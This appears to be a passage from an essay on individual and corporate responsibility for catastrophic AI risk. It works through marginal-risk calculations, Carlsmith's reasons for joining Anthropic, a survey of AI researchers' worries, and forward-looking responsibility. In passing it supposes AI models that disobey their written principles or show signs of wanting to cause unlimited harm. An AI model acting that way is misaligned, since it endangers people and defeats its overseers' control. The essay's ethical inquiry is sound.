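David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit organisation Evitable, thinks marginal risk is an excuse for building dangerous systems. He compares AI companies with laboratories that make viruses more dangerous to study them. If a laboratory is so careless that it has a 1 per cent chance each month of starting a pandemic, its conduct doesn't become acceptable because another laboratory is equally careless.

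When risks are small and independent, marginal-risk reasoning, done properly, provides almost no excuse for imposing a risk because others do too. If your laboratory and another each have an independent 1 per cent chance of starting a pandemic each month, together they have a 1.99 per cent chance, and closing yours would remove 0.99 percentage points of it. The other laboratory's carelessness barely reduces your marginal risk.

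When several developers each impose a large risk, each one's marginal contribution to the joint risk can be small. Suppose three AI developers are each independently 80 per cent likely to cause a disaster. The joint risk is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 per cent. Without one of them it would be 1 − 0.2², or 96 per cent, so each developer's marginal risk is only 3.2 percentage points. All three can truthfully give this figure, but their marginal risks add up to 9.6 points, which leaves 89.6 points of the joint risk unaccounted for. If the developers had started one after another, the first would have added 80 points, the second 16 and the third 3.2, although all three were equally dangerous.

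Krueger had suggested that with three to ten leading developers, one developer's marginal risk would be between a third and a tenth of the total. A reader challenged this with a similar example, in which each of three developers has an 80 per cent chance of building a system powerful enough to kill everyone. The first such system determines the outcome, and it has a 10 per cent chance of being safe. The risk of disaster is 89.28 per cent with three developers and 86.4 per cent with two, a difference of 2.88 points. Krueger agreed that his estimate was too simple, because risks can be overdetermined and developers who use the same technology may fail in the same way.

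This is a fair correction to his arithmetic, but it doesn't make the third developer's conduct acceptable. If the disaster would kill eight billion people, adding 3.2 percentage points of risk amounts to 256 million expected deaths. Each developer is also a NESS condition of the 99.2 per cent risk, since any two could produce a risk of only 96 per cent.

Krueger also objects that a company can keep its marginal risk low by taking small steps. Suppose ten companies each add one percentage point to the risk in a month, and each compares itself with what the others have already done. Each addition is small, but the total rises by ten points. The companies can do the same the next month, starting from the higher total.

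Even so, a company deciding whether to close on its own needs to know its marginal risk, because in the 80 per cent example its closure would remove only 3.2 of the 99.2 percentage points of risk. If all three developers agreed to stop, they would remove all 99.2 points. A company that considers only its marginal risk may conclude that its choices matter little and never seek such an agreement.

### Joining a laboratory to make it safer

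Some people join AI companies because they think they will lower the total risk. Carlsmith explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* why he did so in November 2025. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, much of it studying catastrophic risks from AI. Anthropic hired him to help design Claude's character and the written principles that guide it.

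Carlsmith thinks AI has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important role in that. He believes that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that the only viable justification for trying to build it now is that somebody else might do so anyway.

Carlsmith still thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm. It can study the most advanced models and publish what it finds, set an example for the industry, and argue for regulation with some authority. He weighs these benefits against its "marginal role" in speeding up the race, and he feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He adds that even if the company does more harm than good, an individual's work there may still make things better.

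Carlsmith points out that his comparison depends on what Anthropic's staff would be doing if the company didn't exist. The world without Anthropic looks better if they would all be doing safety research at universities than if they would be working for a less careful rival. One reader objected that Carlsmith had made the case against joining Anthropic and then joined it, and thought Carlsmith could do more by working for an international treaty to restrain all the companies. Carlsmith supports such restraint, but he doesn't want to rely on it entirely, and he thinks people inside the companies can help bring it about.

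In the discussion of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, another reader asked why Carlsmith would accept shares in a company whose safety he might have to judge, since he could lose a fortune by concluding that it should stop. Carlsmith agreed that this was a real conflict of interest. He decided to accept the shares for now, partly to give money away and partly for his own and his family's security, and said he would keep reviewing the decision. Another Anthropic employee said the value of his shares hardly affected his judgement. He may be right, but people are poor judges of their own biases, and it is especially convenient to believe that one's well-paid job makes the world safer.

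Carlsmith also considers the argument that each company should stop because that is what it would want all of them to do. He replies that some competitors would carry on whatever anyone else did, so Anthropic's restraint wouldn't make them stop. This seems right about the most determined competitors, but others might stop if Anthropic did. In an interview quoted in the same discussion, Holden Karnofsky, speaking for himself, says he would stop if he ran a company whose AI could cause unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If he couldn't tell whether the AI was dangerous, his decision would depend largely on what stopping would achieve. Announcing a stop would be worth much more if it led to serious regulation than if competitors laughed at it.

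Ruth can't simply use Carlsmith's defence. He was hired to improve how Anthropic's models behave, whereas her work makes models more powerful, which he thinks is one of the downsides that the benefits have to outweigh. She could argue that a company has to build leading models to study them and to influence governments. Some capabilities researchers at Anthropic do believe that their work lowers the overall risk. One of them puts the chance that this is a horrible mistake at around 25 per cent. For the work to lower the expected risk at those odds, the harm it would do if he is wrong must be less than three times the good it would do if he is right.

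Carlsmith's own work might also contribute to a catastrophe, even if it lowers the probability of one. He thinks most of the danger comes from models that disobey their written principles, but he sees some danger from models that follow them, because the principles might be badly designed.

### Raising the risk and lowering it

Suppose Ruth's laboratory is again one of three, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Besides her training method, she invents a monitoring tool. All three laboratories adopt it, and it cuts each one's chance from 10 to 9 per cent. The joint risk falls to 24.64 per cent. It would have been 27.09 per cent if she had never worked in AI, so she has lowered it by about 2.45 points, or 196 million expected deaths. If she had invented the tool but not the training method, the joint risk would have been lower still, by about 0.0075 of a point,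 or roughly 600,000 expected deaths.

A contribution account should treat her acts separately, as with the mining team that brought a monitoring system. Her training method contributes to the risk, and her tool doesn't. It would be wrong to call her a danger to humanity when everyone is safer because of her. But her tool doesn't make the training method harmless, just as saving a hundred lives doesn't entitle a surgeon to drive home drunk.

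If Ruth could have invented the tool at a university, she can't use it to justify her work on capabilities. If inventing it took knowledge that only a laboratory's capabilities researchers could have gained, and she had good evidence of this when she took the job, she may have been justified in doing that work, even though it contributed to the risk.

Companies need the same scrutiny. Anthropic argues that a developer that falls behind loses its ability to do safety research. This may be true of research that requires the newest models, but it is less plausible for research that people could do with older ones. Companies also can't all defend themselves by claiming to be more careful than their rivals, since they can't all be right.

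### What researchers expect

Whether Ruth is to blame depends partly on what she could have foreseen. Researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that, of 3,718 answers, only 3.4 per cent mentioned existential risk and 4.0 per cent mentioned keeping AI under control or in line with human values. More mentioned malicious use (10.6 per cent), other misuse (9.9 per cent), misinformation (8.8 per cent) and jobs (7.1 per cent). The figure for existential risk was about the same in universities and in industry.

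Karanam concludes that few AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction. The answers suggest this, but they don't show how likely researchers think extinction is. A researcher who put the chance at 5 per cent might still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening, while one who put it at one in a thousand might mention extinction because it would be so terrible. To find out what researchers could reasonably be blamed for ignoring, we would need to ask them about probabilities and how carefully they had considered the question.

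The survey also covered people in universities, companies and governments, many of whom may never work on the most advanced systems. Someone who trains a model to read X-rays may have had little reason to think about human extinction, but Ruth has had plenty of reason to, because companies like hers publish policies about catastrophic risk. If she has never considered the subject, that is probably because she didn't want to.

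Some critics say that working at an AI laboratory is worse than working for a tobacco company, since tobacco kills about eight million people a year and superintelligence might kill eight billion. A researcher who has studied the arguments and honestly concluded that the danger is negligible is less to blame than one who agrees with the critics and keeps working for the salary. The first researcher may still have been careless if he stopped looking as soon as he found an argument he liked.

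Carlsmith's double-digit probability of catastrophe is a judgement about what the evidence supports, not a measured chance. Another careful person might look at the same evidence and say 1 per cent.

This is especially important if the laboratories' dangers have a common source, such as a possible flaw in today's training methods. If that flaw is the whole danger, the 10 per cent reflects our ignorance of whether it exists. If it doesn't exist, Ruth has exposed people to a risk only relative to the available evidence, as the shovellers did when the lake had a forgotten drain. That is enough to call her careless, even if nobody was ever in danger.

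It also makes her marginal risk very hard to estimate. We can't tell 27.09 per cent from 27.10 when we can't tell 1 per cent from 20, and if she also works on safety, we may not know whether she raises the total or lowers it. To decide whether she is a NESS condition, we need to know whether her work is a necessary part of something sufficient to create the danger, such as a system of a certain power, but we don't need an exact probability. That is a hard question too, but engineers can at least investigate it.

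### Who should steer AI

Many other people pass the same test. Ruth's laboratory needs chips, electricity and investors' money to train its models, and someone supplied each of them. Customers' subscriptions help pay for the next model. If all these people contribute to the risk, we can't tell how much to ask of someone just from knowing that they contribute.

Persson and Hedlund address this question by borrowing from debates about climate change. They focus on *forward-looking responsibility*, the responsibility to steer AI in a good direction, rather than on blame after something has gone wrong. They consider dividing this responsibility according to effectiveness, equality, desert, need or ability. To apply desert before any harm has occurred, they suggest basing it on the risks and possible benefits that people create. On that basis, people who work on AI have more responsibility than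 most, and the companies and governments involved usually have more than any individual. Dividing responsibility by ability gives much the same result, since companies and governments have more knowledge, money and power.

If we divide responsibility according to the risks people create, we still have to decide how to measure those risks. Measured by marginal risk, the three developers in the 80 per cent example together created only 9.6 of the 99.2 percentage points of risk. A sufficient-set account counts all three as contributing to the full risk, but leaves open how much each should do about it. A researcher whose marginal risk is zero may therefore still have a responsibility to help make AI safer.

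Persson and Hedlund add that it makes little sense to give people responsibility without influence. Ruth can't be responsible for her laboratory's safety if nobody tells her how dangerous its models are or listens when she objects. Anthropic's policy gives its employees some of this influence. It requires the company to show unredacted risk reports to at least 200 of them and to let employees report breaches of the policy anonymously. The company has also promised not to use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. At a laboratory with such rules, Ruth would have less excuse for keeping quiet, even if her leaving would change nothing.
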